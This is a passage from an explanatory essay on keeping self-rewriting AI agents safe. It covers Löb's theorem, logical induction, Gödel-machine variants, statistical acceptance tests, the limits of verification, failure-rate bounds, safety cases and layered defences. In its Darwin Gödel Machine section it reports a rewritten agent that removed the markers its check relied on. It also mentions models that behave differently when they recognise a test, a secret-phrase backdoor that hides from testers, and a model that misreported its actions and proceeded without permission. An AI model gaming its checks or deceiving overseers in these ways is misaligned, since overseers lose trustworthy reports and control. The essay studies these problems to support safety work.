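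The "therefore" step assumes that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove that opening all the gates during a storm is safe, and its proofs would be worthless. So if T is sound, the agent can't complete the argument, even though the successor follows the same rule.

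A successor may be perfectly safe even if the agent cannot prove it. The agent can still approve a successor if it can list the successor's possible actions and prove each one safe, but then it has already done most of the successor's thinking. Limiting the length of proofs does not generally help, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

### A chain of weaker systems

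People who use a formal system usually believe it is sound without having proved it. A designer can add this belief to an agent's original system, T₀, as an axiom. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because it can fill the gap in the argument about the dam.

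The successor is then weaker than its parent. An agent that starts in T₃ can approve a successor in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. That allows three rewrites, and the agent in T₀ can't approve another of the same kind. An agent that starts in T_k gets k rewrites. With k = 1,000 and one rewrite a day, the agent runs out of rewrites in less than three years.

A designer can start with a much larger k, since it takes hardly any more space to write down. An agent can also start in a system that assumes every numbered system is sound, then choose k when it first rewrites itself. After that choice, it can still rewrite itself only a finite number of times. The larger problem is that each generation can prove less than the one before, so an agent in T₅ can't approve a successor that is better at mathematics, which is often the reason for building one. The method also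 assumes throughout that T₀ is sound. If T₀ proves a falsehood, the systems above it prove it too.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Another way round the obstacle is to stop requiring certainty. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out how a set of beliefs could describe itself accurately if they came in degrees. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proved that a consistent language of sufficient power can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false".

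Christiano and colleagues assigned each sentence a probability and let sentences mention those probabilities. Consider the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5". Suppose the assignment gives probability 1 to every true statement about its own exact values and 0 to every false one. If the sentence's probability is below 0.5, the sentence is true, so its probability should be 1. If its probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so its probability should be 0. Both cases are contradictory.

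They therefore required only that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the assignment gives probability 1 to the claim that it does. The assignment need not give probability 1 to the exact value. The troublesome sentence can then have a probability of exactly 0.5 without contradiction. The assignment gives probability 1 to the claim that this value is between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any closer pair of numbers on either side of 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to the claim that it is below 0.5.

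This gives up only an arbitrarily small amount of precision. But the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that such an assignment exists without giving a way to compute it, as Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. A designer therefore can't build an agent that uses the assignment, and the result includes no rule for deciding whether to approve a successor.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that a computer could in principle run. It expresses its beliefs as prices. A share in "the millionth digit of π is 7" pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a sensible price before anyone has calculated the digit is about 0.1. The logical inductor sets prices each day so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a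 limited amount. If it kept underpricing statements of some recognisable kind, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them, so it has to correct such errors eventually.

Logical inductors trust their own future beliefs. Suppose an inductor now thinks a conjecture is unlikely. Conditional on its considering the conjecture more than 95% likely on some future day, its current probability for the conjecture is at least 95%. It expects its later self to change its mind only for good reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem lets the inductor condition only on an approximate future probability, again because of self-referential sentences. Take the sentence "on that day, this sentence's probability will be below 0.5". If the inductor conditions on that probability being exactly 0.5, it considers the sentence almost certainly false, but if it conditions only on the probability being extremely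 close to 0.5, it considers the sentence about 50% likely.

The theorem holds only in the long run. It gives no time by which the inductor's self-trust must be accurate, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An inductor also does not fully trust its underlying axioms and rules. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls this limited trust finitary. Roughly, the inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up within any given number of steps, which is weaker than confidence that none ever will.

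Trusting what a successor does also requires more than trusting its beliefs. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, reports only a limited tiling result for agents that make decisions using logical induction.

### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) count one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. A property tiles if an agent that has it trusts its later self to keep it. Their agents maximise expected value and don't need proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from trusting a successor.

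The agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on the agent's behaviour and not, for instance, on whether its code is in C++ or Python. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They consider this theorem unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one calculation, which leaves no later decision to trust.

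A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, which can lead it to a worse outcome than it could have reached. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green is worth $2, so it may press red twice and get $5 instead of $10. This agent would gain by turning itself into one that chooses complete plans, so the theorem for agents that choose one action at a time has to assume that situations like this don't occur.

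Their main theorem is about a self-modification that forces a single later action. The agent values this modification as much as leaving itself alone and happening to take that action later. It knows that it will choose its later action by the same rule it uses now, and it expects that choice to be at least as good as the forced one, so it has nothing to gain by forcing it. The agent can conclude this without knowing which action the rule will select. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for this in what they called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

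The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must be able to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The theorem also assumes that every modification works as intended, so it doesn't cover those that go wrong.

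Even with these assumptions, the result shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent, in which case it might do so anyway. An agent with a harmful goal would keep that goal for the same reasons. The result is therefore about whether safety lasts, and someone has to establish separately that the agent was safe to begin with. In *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, Demski concedes that proving absolute safety from no assumptions is impossible. He wants researchers to keep track of their assumptions and connect them into a rigorous argument.

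### From proof to test

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) proposed a self-rewriting agent that relies on proof. The agent does its ordinary work while a part of it searches for proofs. It has axioms about its hardware, environment, goal and code, and it rewrites itself when it proves that switching to the new code now would yield more expected value than continuing with the old code and the search. It can rewrite almost anything this way, even its axioms, proof searcher and goal, but it can adopt a new goal only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

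The machine adopts only improvements it can prove beneficial. Löb's theorem makes this a serious restriction because, if the new version will also act on proofs, showing that it will do well may require assuming that its proofs will be true. Everyday improvements are hard to prove too. For example, whether a coding assistant gains from an extra tool depends on how its underlying language model reacts, and no one has axioms that describe that reaction.

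Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with tests. Their system started with one coding agent, a fixed language model with a small program that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test results, then proposed and coded an improvement to its own program. The system tested the new agent on ten programming tasks and, if it did well enough, on more, up to 200.

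The system archived any rewritten agent that still ran and could still edit code, even if it was not an improvement, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. Twice in one run, an ancestor of the eventual best agent scored lower than its own parent. An agent that accepted only provable improvements, or only measured ones, would have rejected those rewrites.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. Its program had better editing tools and made several attempts at each task, and a second model chose between them. Most of these tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model since replaced by far stronger ones, so the gains now matter mainly as evidence that the method can work. The improved program also helped other models, raising the success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%.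 The method did worse in two comparison tests, one where the agent that wrote the changes never improved and one without an archive.

The results also show how tests can overstate the gains from a rewrite. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks the system had used during its search, but 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both. Choosing the highest scorer among many agents tends to favour lucky ones, which probably explains part of the gap between the best agent's two scores.

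Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and reported no evidence of harmful behaviour. They also tried the method on the problem of language models claiming to have used a tool when they haven't. Sakana AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, reported that one rewritten agent scored well on this by removing the markers that the check needed to detect false claims, even though its instructions forbade this. A system that selects rewrites by score would have favoured this agent, although its score no longer reflected whether it made false claims.

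Later systems change how agents are selected or let an agent rewrite more. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by a measure that covers all its descendants, which is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of judging a rewrite by everything that follows from it. Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also let the agent edit the procedure for making modifications.

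An agent's freedom to change itself can make its test results less reliable. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that the important question is whether the rule driving the changes keeps the whole family of systems it can reach statistically safe. For example, an agent that can make itself large enough to memorise every test question can score perfectly without having learned anything useful.

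### Spending an error budget

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require weaker evidence than Schmidhuber did but stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues did. Their machine adopts a rewrite only if fresh test results provide strong statistical evidence that the new version beats the current one on a stated measure. The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance that the machine will ever adopt a rewrite that isn't an improvement.

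Testing each rewrite separately at the usual 5% level doesn't achieve this. If ten rewrites in a row are useless, the chance of adopting at least one is up to 40%, and after a hundred it is up to 99.4%. Wu and colleagues instead treat δ as a budget. Before attempt number k, the machine sets aside an allowance of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)],

and adopts the rewrite only if evidence that strong would turn up with probability at most α_k for a rewrite that was no improvement. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the allowances. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel when one adds them up, and the total after K attempts is δ·[1 − 1/(K + 1)]. It gets closer to δ forever without reaching it. Every attempt uses up its allowance, including those that fail.

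A smaller allowance requires more evidence. To have a probability of at least 1 − β of accepting a rewrite that raises the average score by μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough to compare the two versions on

n > (2/μ²)·[√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β)]²

test cases. The table takes δ = 5%, β = 10% and an improvement of 0.02.

| Attempt | Allowance | Total spent | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 59,000 |
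| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 126,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000005% | just under 5% | 249,000 |

Staying within the budget takes surprisingly little extra testing, since the millionth attempt needs only about four times as many test cases as the first. Shrinking improvements add more. If the gain falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the number of cases quadruples, and gains usually shrink as a system gets better.

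If the test size stays fixed, the machine misses more and more good rewrites. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a rewrite with a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 test cases had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level. At the level allowed for the tenth attempt, its chance was 4.6%, and even the best possible test would have passed it only 14.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed ceiling, the expected number of rewrites the machine ever accepts is finite. Like the agent at the bottom of the chain of formal systems, it eventually stops rewriting itself, though here the designer may be able to avoid this by running larger tests.

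In 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each, on a small numerical problem where the true value of every rewrite was known, a machine that adopted any rewrite that looked better on eight test cases made at least one bad change in 76.5% of the runs. The machine with the error budget made none and ended with a slightly better success rate, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but needed about nine times as many test cases. A machine that tested each rewrite at the ordinary 5% level also made no bad changes, and it used fewer test cases than the machine with the error budget.

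In a second set of simulations, between 0.15% and 0.20% of the runs contained a mistake under the budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under ordinary testing. Almost all the mistakes the budget prevented were rewrites that made no difference, and the machine performed worse in the end because it rejected more good rewrites. These results are a weak argument for a strict budget where a useless rewrite is harmless and people can undo it. A budget makes more sense when a single bad rewrite could be hard to reverse.

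Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier. The first proposal was to continue training with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step). On 25,000 randomly drawn images, only the new version was right on 3,941 and only the old version on 954, so the machine adopted the change. Accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second proposal looked 0.4 percentage points better in development, but on a fresh draw only the old version was right on 405 images and only the new version on 401, so the machine rejected it. By then it had used 3.33% of its 5% budget. This run of two proposals shows that the procedure works in practice, but it is far too short to measure how often the machine makes mistakes.

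Feng and colleagues had studied a similar problem in 2021, in rules for approving updates to software that makes medical predictions. If a regulator approves any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the current version, ten updates can lose ten points. Wu and colleagues avoid this by requiring each update to be strictly better than the current version.

The guarantee covers only the average score on the chosen measure. Suppose a rewritten assistant completes 2% more tasks but deletes a user's files once in 10,000 tasks. Its average score goes up, so it can pass the test every time. The guarantee also fails if the tasks change after the test, or if the process that proposes rewrites has already seen the test cases.

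The guarantee also depends on a part of the system that the agent can't rewrite, which contains the evaluator, the test data, the statistical test and the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues say that any change to this part needs a separate argument. The guarantee would not cover an agent like the one that removed the markers, because that agent had altered its own check. The agent can freely change how it comes up with rewrites, since the guarantee holds for any source of proposals. Two frameworks from 2026 build on the same statistical ideas. Sengupta's places the tests inside a larger agent whose rewrites change the tasks it later faces, but Sengupta does not prove that this combination is safe.

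## Certifying part of what a system does

Wu and colleagues' machine tests whether a new version of a system scores better than the current one. A better score doesn't make either version safe, and a company deploying an agent would want a certificate that it will never do certain things. Such a certificate would have to cover everything the agent might ever do, and the halting problem rules out any general method of issuing one. Designers therefore have to decide which part of the agent's behaviour to certify and how strong the guarantee should be.

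### Why no checker works for every agent

Nayebi proves in Proposition 4 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. This matters if an attacker overwrites the five scores in Nayebi's assistant, because someone then has to judge an agent whose code could be anything.

The proof works like the one for Rice's theorem. For any program P, we can construct an agent that runs P and disables its own off switch if P ever halts. A procedure that could decide, for every such agent, whether it will disable its off switch would also solve the halting problem.

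Simulating a predictable agent for long enough will reveal any misbehavior. But no amount of simulation can confirm that it will never misbehave, because an agent that has behaved well for a million steps may disable its switch at the next step.

Nayebi extends the result to checkers that get help, for instance from a debate in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Even if that help could settle the halting problem for every ordinary program, agents could use it too, and by a version of Turing's argument no checker with the same help could judge all of them.

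A developer can still prove that a particular agent is safe, such as one that controls only a building's lights and can't reach its own power supply. Proposition 4 also treats an agent as unsafe if it has any chance of misbehaving, however small. Most language models choose each word at random and give nearly every word at least a tiny probability, so almost all of them could produce a forbidden message. This standard therefore classes nearly all language models as unsafe, so it is useless for choosing between them.

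Nayebi draws three options from the result. Developers can restrict themselves to agents simple enough to check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response instead of verification. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the agents, and pursues the other two options. That prediction is probably right for general-purpose assistants, which people want because they can do many things, but it is less convincing where a failure could kill people. The engineers of the Airbus program that Astrée proved free of run-time errors accepted restrictions, avoiding several ordinary features of its programming language, such as recursion.

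### Checking a fixed number of steps

Nayebi's Proposition 5 uses the statistical option and covers only the first H steps. The verifier simulates the agent in its environment many times, for up to H steps each time, and records 1 if the agent violates corrigibility and 0 if it doesn't. It adds random noise to each record to protect private data, averages the records, and declares the agent safe if the average is below 1/4. The running time doesn't grow exponentially with H, and Nayebi considers the check practical for the thousands of tokens that current adversarial tests cover.

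But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero chance of misbehaving within H steps, and this procedure can't establish that. With 1,000 runs and the least noise Nayebi allows, an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs still passes more than 99.9% of the time.

A better procedure wouldn't fix this. An agent could guess a solution to a hard scheduling puzzle at random and disable its off switch only if the guess is correct. Its chance of misbehaving would be zero only if the puzzle had no solution. A fast and reliable test for zero would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution. Hardly any computer scientists believe such a method exists, so Proposition 5 as stated is almost certainly false.

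A verifier can easily distinguish agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave in, for example, at least 1% of runs by sampling their runs. Yao claims that verification stays hard even with some tolerance for error, but defines one kind of tolerance as a distance, so a policy must be safe on every input and on every other input within ε of it. This is stricter than ordinary safety, so a proof that it is hard to check doesn't show that verification is hard when rare failures are tolerated.

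An agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave also passes every time, because the test covers only the first H steps. Nayebi also claims that a company could have an agent audited without disclosing its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its logs. In the proof, however, the company sends nothing and the verifier reruns the test itself, so the verifier must at least be able to run the agent.

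### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) presents a trilemma in which a checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. A checker counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

| Property given up | Example | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Solvers that search every case inside a small network | A definite answer, after a time that can grow exponentially with the network |
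| Completeness | Methods that track the range of values passing through a network | Quick certificates for some safe systems, or for some of the inputs |
| Soundness | Scores from a learned reward or a benchmark | Quick verdicts that sometimes pass an unsafe system |

One of Agarwal's two arguments for the trilemma is about computation. Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero, so each unit is either on or off. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, and it may behave differently in each. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of these networks is as hard as the scheduling puzzle. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete checker. Agarwal notes that current language models don't strictly belong to that class because their memory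 and numerical precision are limited, so the 2017 result is the one that applies to them.

The other argument is statistical. A fast checker can query a system only a limited number of times. For any such list of queries, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give identical answers, so a checker that never passes the misaligned system must also reject the aligned one.

The statistical barrier assumes that the checker sees only the answers. A checker that reads the weights can distinguish two networks that gave the same answers. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if hard puzzles could be solved quickly, but a checker could then work out the verdict from the weights. So for checkers that read weights, only the computational argument supports the trilemma, but it is sufficient.

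### Testing the running example

Agarwal illustrates both arguments with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. Agarwal compares an aligned system, where θ = 0.04, with a misaligned one, where θ = 0.06. Their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a checker that tests 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 can't distinguish them.

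But the checker has the limit, 0.05, so it can query the system at x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is 0.05 or more and the checker rejects the system. This single query never passes a misaligned system, and it rejects an aligned one only when θ is exactly 0.05.

Agarwal nevertheless proves that a sound checker that asks n questions must wrongly reject the aligned systems in some interval at least 1/[2(n + 1)] wide, which is 5% of the whole range for nine questions. The proof sets the limit on what counts as aligned after the checker has chosen its questions, placing it in the middle of the widest gap between them. Developers normally set this limit before they start checking.

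The bound can fail even for a checker that doesn't know the limit θ beforehand. The checker can ask about 0.5 first, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. With ten questions it locates θ to within about 0.001, while Agarwal's formula gives a minimum error of about 0.045. The bound therefore holds only if the checker picks all its questions in advance and someone else picks the limit afterwards.

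The example is easy because one number determines everything the system does. A language model has billions of weights, and its answer to one question doesn't determine its answer to the next. Someone could train a model to behave well unless a message contains a secret phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase would see only good behaviour. For systems this flexible, the statistical argument applies to anyone who can only ask questions. Reading the weights might help, but no fast method is both sound and complete for every network, unless computational problems believed to be hard have fast solutions. Worst-case theorems don't establish whether the networks developers actually train are among the hard cases.

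### Certifying half of a region

Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 internal units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. After training, it was right on 95% of a grid of test points. Agarwal then applied interval bound propagation, a sound method that tracks ranges of values, as did the program analyser that raised a false alarm about x·x + 1. The method produces a guaranteed minimum for the output.

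Agarwal tried this on ten nested squares that covered between 4% and 100% of the region. The method certified squares covering up to 49% of the region and none of the larger ones. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

The statistical argument doesn't apply to this method, which reads the weights, although Agarwal presents the shortfall as the gap that argument predicts. The network was only 95% accurate, so it may also break the rule somewhere in the region, in which case the method was correct not to certify all of it. If the network obeys the rule with some margin, a developer can certify the rest by cutting the region into smaller squares, because smaller ranges give tighter results. Cutting each input's range into ten parts produces 100 squares here, but a network with 100 inputs would need 10^100 pieces. The 49% therefore describes only one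 method on one tiny network, but the growth in the number of pieces is a real obstacle for large networks.

Agarwal recommends that every safety claim specify which of the three properties the developer gave up, which inputs the guarantee covers, and what it does not cover. One of Agarwal's examples is OpenAI's 2023 claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test prompts, and the result gave no bound for other prompts.

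### What a clean test run can support

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this is close to e^−3, or about 5%. So after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't give the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.

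| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one copy, at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Nayebi's verifier could report such a bound instead of declaring the agent safe. After 3,000 clean runs of H steps, it could put the failure rate at no more than about one run in a thousand. That may be enough for an agent that a small team uses occasionally. If people run the agent a million times a day, the same bound allows about a thousand failures a day.

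In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing can't establish the reliability such software needs. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and demonstrating that through test flights would take hundreds of thousands of years. The paper also examines two alternatives. Developers can fix each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the growth in time between failures, but Butler and Finelli showed that this still requires far too much testing. Developers can also have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. That gives a very low failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and testing can't establish independence at such low rates either.

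AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, because they can run many copies at once. A million copies would run for a total of three billion hours in about four months, but this helps only if an hour of simulation is as varied as an hour of real use.

Developers who repair a system partway through testing also have to restart the count with new trials. Suppose an agent fails on trial 2,000, the developer retrains it, and it then passes the same 2,000 trials. Those trials are no longer a fair sample, because the developer used one of them to change the agent.

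### When use differs from the test

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Suppose a developer writes 30 test scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the 3,000 trials provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

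People may also use a system differently after it has been tested. Suppose an assistant passes 3,000 tests in English, but after its release 2% of questions arrive in other languages, and it fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound. A tester who expects this can sample each language separately, but can't sample kinds of use that don't exist yet.

Rare failures are a bigger problem when someone is looking for them. Suppose an assistant fails on one prompt in a million. Ordinary users will hardly ever come across such a prompt, but an attacker who automatically tries a few million random prompts will probably find one and can then reuse it. An attacker who learns from near misses may need far fewer attempts. To support a claim about attackers, a developer has to have skilled people attack the system, and the result depends on how skilled those people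 are and how much time they spend.

A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. Even a billion trials without a failure would then be evidence only about how it behaves when it recognises one.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Proof can establish failure rates too low for testing to confirm, if the designer accepts that the proof holds only within a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

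For an agent that controls a dam, the world model could describe how rainfall and gate positions change the water level, with a probability for each size of storm. The specification could be that the chance of water going over the wall in any year is below one in a million. The verifier would then have to prove this for the agent's control program, covering every combination of water level and weather in the model.

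Proposition 4 doesn't rule this out, because nobody has to judge arbitrary agents. The developer rejects every control program that comes without a proof, including some safe ones, and so gives up completeness. Finding a proof may take a long time, but checking one is quick and needs only a small program. A powerful AI system could write both the control program and the proof, and people wouldn't have to trust the system, because the checker accepts only valid proofs.

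The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. Suppose the proof gives a risk of one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance the model omits something important, such as a landslide into the reservoir. The overall risk could then be about 1%, and a better proof wouldn't lower it. If the model is learned from data, an agent that searches hard for good plans may also find the places where the model is wrong, as agents do with the learned simulations discussed earlier.

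Engineers can at least examine the assumption separately from the agent. They can compare the model's predictions with decades of river measurements and have the agent stop if the water level departs from the predictions. This approach suits dams and programs that must never read a certain file. It is much harder to apply to an assistant that talks to people, because nobody has a model that predicts what a conversation will lead someone to do, or a formal definition of manipulation that most people would accept. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker versions of each part. A verifier, for example, can give anything from no quantitative guarantee to a formal proof.

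### Safety cases

Developers of most real systems have to combine evidence such as a proof about one component, test results for another, and an expert's judgement about how people will use the whole. A safety case is the argument that connects this evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers adopted them.

A company might claim that its travel-booking agent makes a harmful booking at most once in 1,000 requests, and never spends more than £2,000 on one. It could support the claim with four narrower ones:

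- On 3,000 past requests, chosen at random, the agent made no harmful booking.
- The staff who reviewed those bookings would have recognised a harmful one.
- Next year's requests will resemble past ones.
- The payment program refuses any amount above £2,000, whatever the agent sends it.

The company can prove the last claim from the payment program's code, and it can test the reviewers by slipping in some harmful bookings to see whether they notice. The claim about next year is a forecast. If the company opens an office abroad, the forecast fails and the 3,000 clean tests lose much of their value, but the proof about payments still holds. Writing the argument out this way shows the company which evidence it has to collect again.

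OpenAI adopted the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" but acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft maker can reuse much of the evidence from its last model, but an AI developer can reuse less because a more capable model may find actions that the previous one never tried.

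OpenAI's guidelines cover only the training of models, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which is one way a clean test can mislead, and to set thresholds that block a run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes who checks the safety case. A colleague of the people who wrote it writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later finds a problem, such as a new security hole, that undermines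 the case, the company is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every run it affects.

A dissenting colleague can find a missing step or an undefended assumption, which is valuable when the people writing the safety case want the training run to go ahead, but can't supply evidence about failures too rare for any test to reveal. A safety case for training also concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so tests of the current version are only indirect evidence about the next one. Most of the argument therefore has to be about what the model can access and who monitors it.

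In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases as a process. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. A company's description of its own process is weak evidence of how strictly it applies that process. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside commentator thezvi wasn't sure the September plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would put it "miles ahead" of current practice.

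The same article covers OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. The new model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. Behaviour that shows up this readily takes few trials to find, and a developer who finds it can decide against a release without a bound on the failure rate.

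## Layers of protection and the failures they share

A developer who can't show that one protection is good enough can add others, so that any one of them can fail without causing harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. The phrase comes from military planning, and nuclear engineers adopted it because even good pumps, valves and operators sometimes fail. The main risk is then that all the protections fail together, and the chance of that depends heavily on whether one cause can defeat them all.

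The psychologist James Reason popularised the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. In Reason's account, some holes are mistakes that people make on the spot, and others are conditions that lie dormant for years, such as a staffing cut. Such a cut can open holes in two slices at once by leaving both the maintenance team and the control room short of people.

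### Prevention, detection and mitigation

In a nuclear power station, sound construction and cautious operating limits help prevent accidents. Instruments detect a dangerous rise in temperature or pressure and trigger a shutdown. If the shutdown fails, a containment building and evacuation plans limit the harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) uses nuclear power as its example of a field where surveillance and emergency response are considered necessary in addition to reliable normal operation.

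The travel company in the earlier example could train its agent to avoid harmful bookings (prevention), have a second program review each booking (detection), and cap each payment at £2,000 (mitigation). The cap reduces the loss from a harmful booking but does not make one less likely. The reviewer helps only if someone acts on its warnings before the payment goes through.

A later layer handles only the cases that get past the earlier ones, which may be unusually hard. Suppose the agent makes a harmful booking in 1% of risky requests, and the reviewer catches 99% of harmful bookings in a general test. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one undetected harmful booking in 10,000 risky requests. But the harmful bookings that a well-trained agent still makes probably look ordinary. If the reviewer catches only 60% of those, the rate is one in 250. The company therefore needs to test the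 reviewer on the agent's own mistakes.

### One common cause among three layers

Suppose three layers each fail in 1% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, all three fail in one in a million of those situations (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

This calculation is wrong when one cause defeats several protections together, which is called a common-cause failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system with two built-in spares. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures, starting with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

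The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures come from common causes that defeat every layer, and that the rest are independent. If each of three layers fails with probability p, the chance that all three fail is

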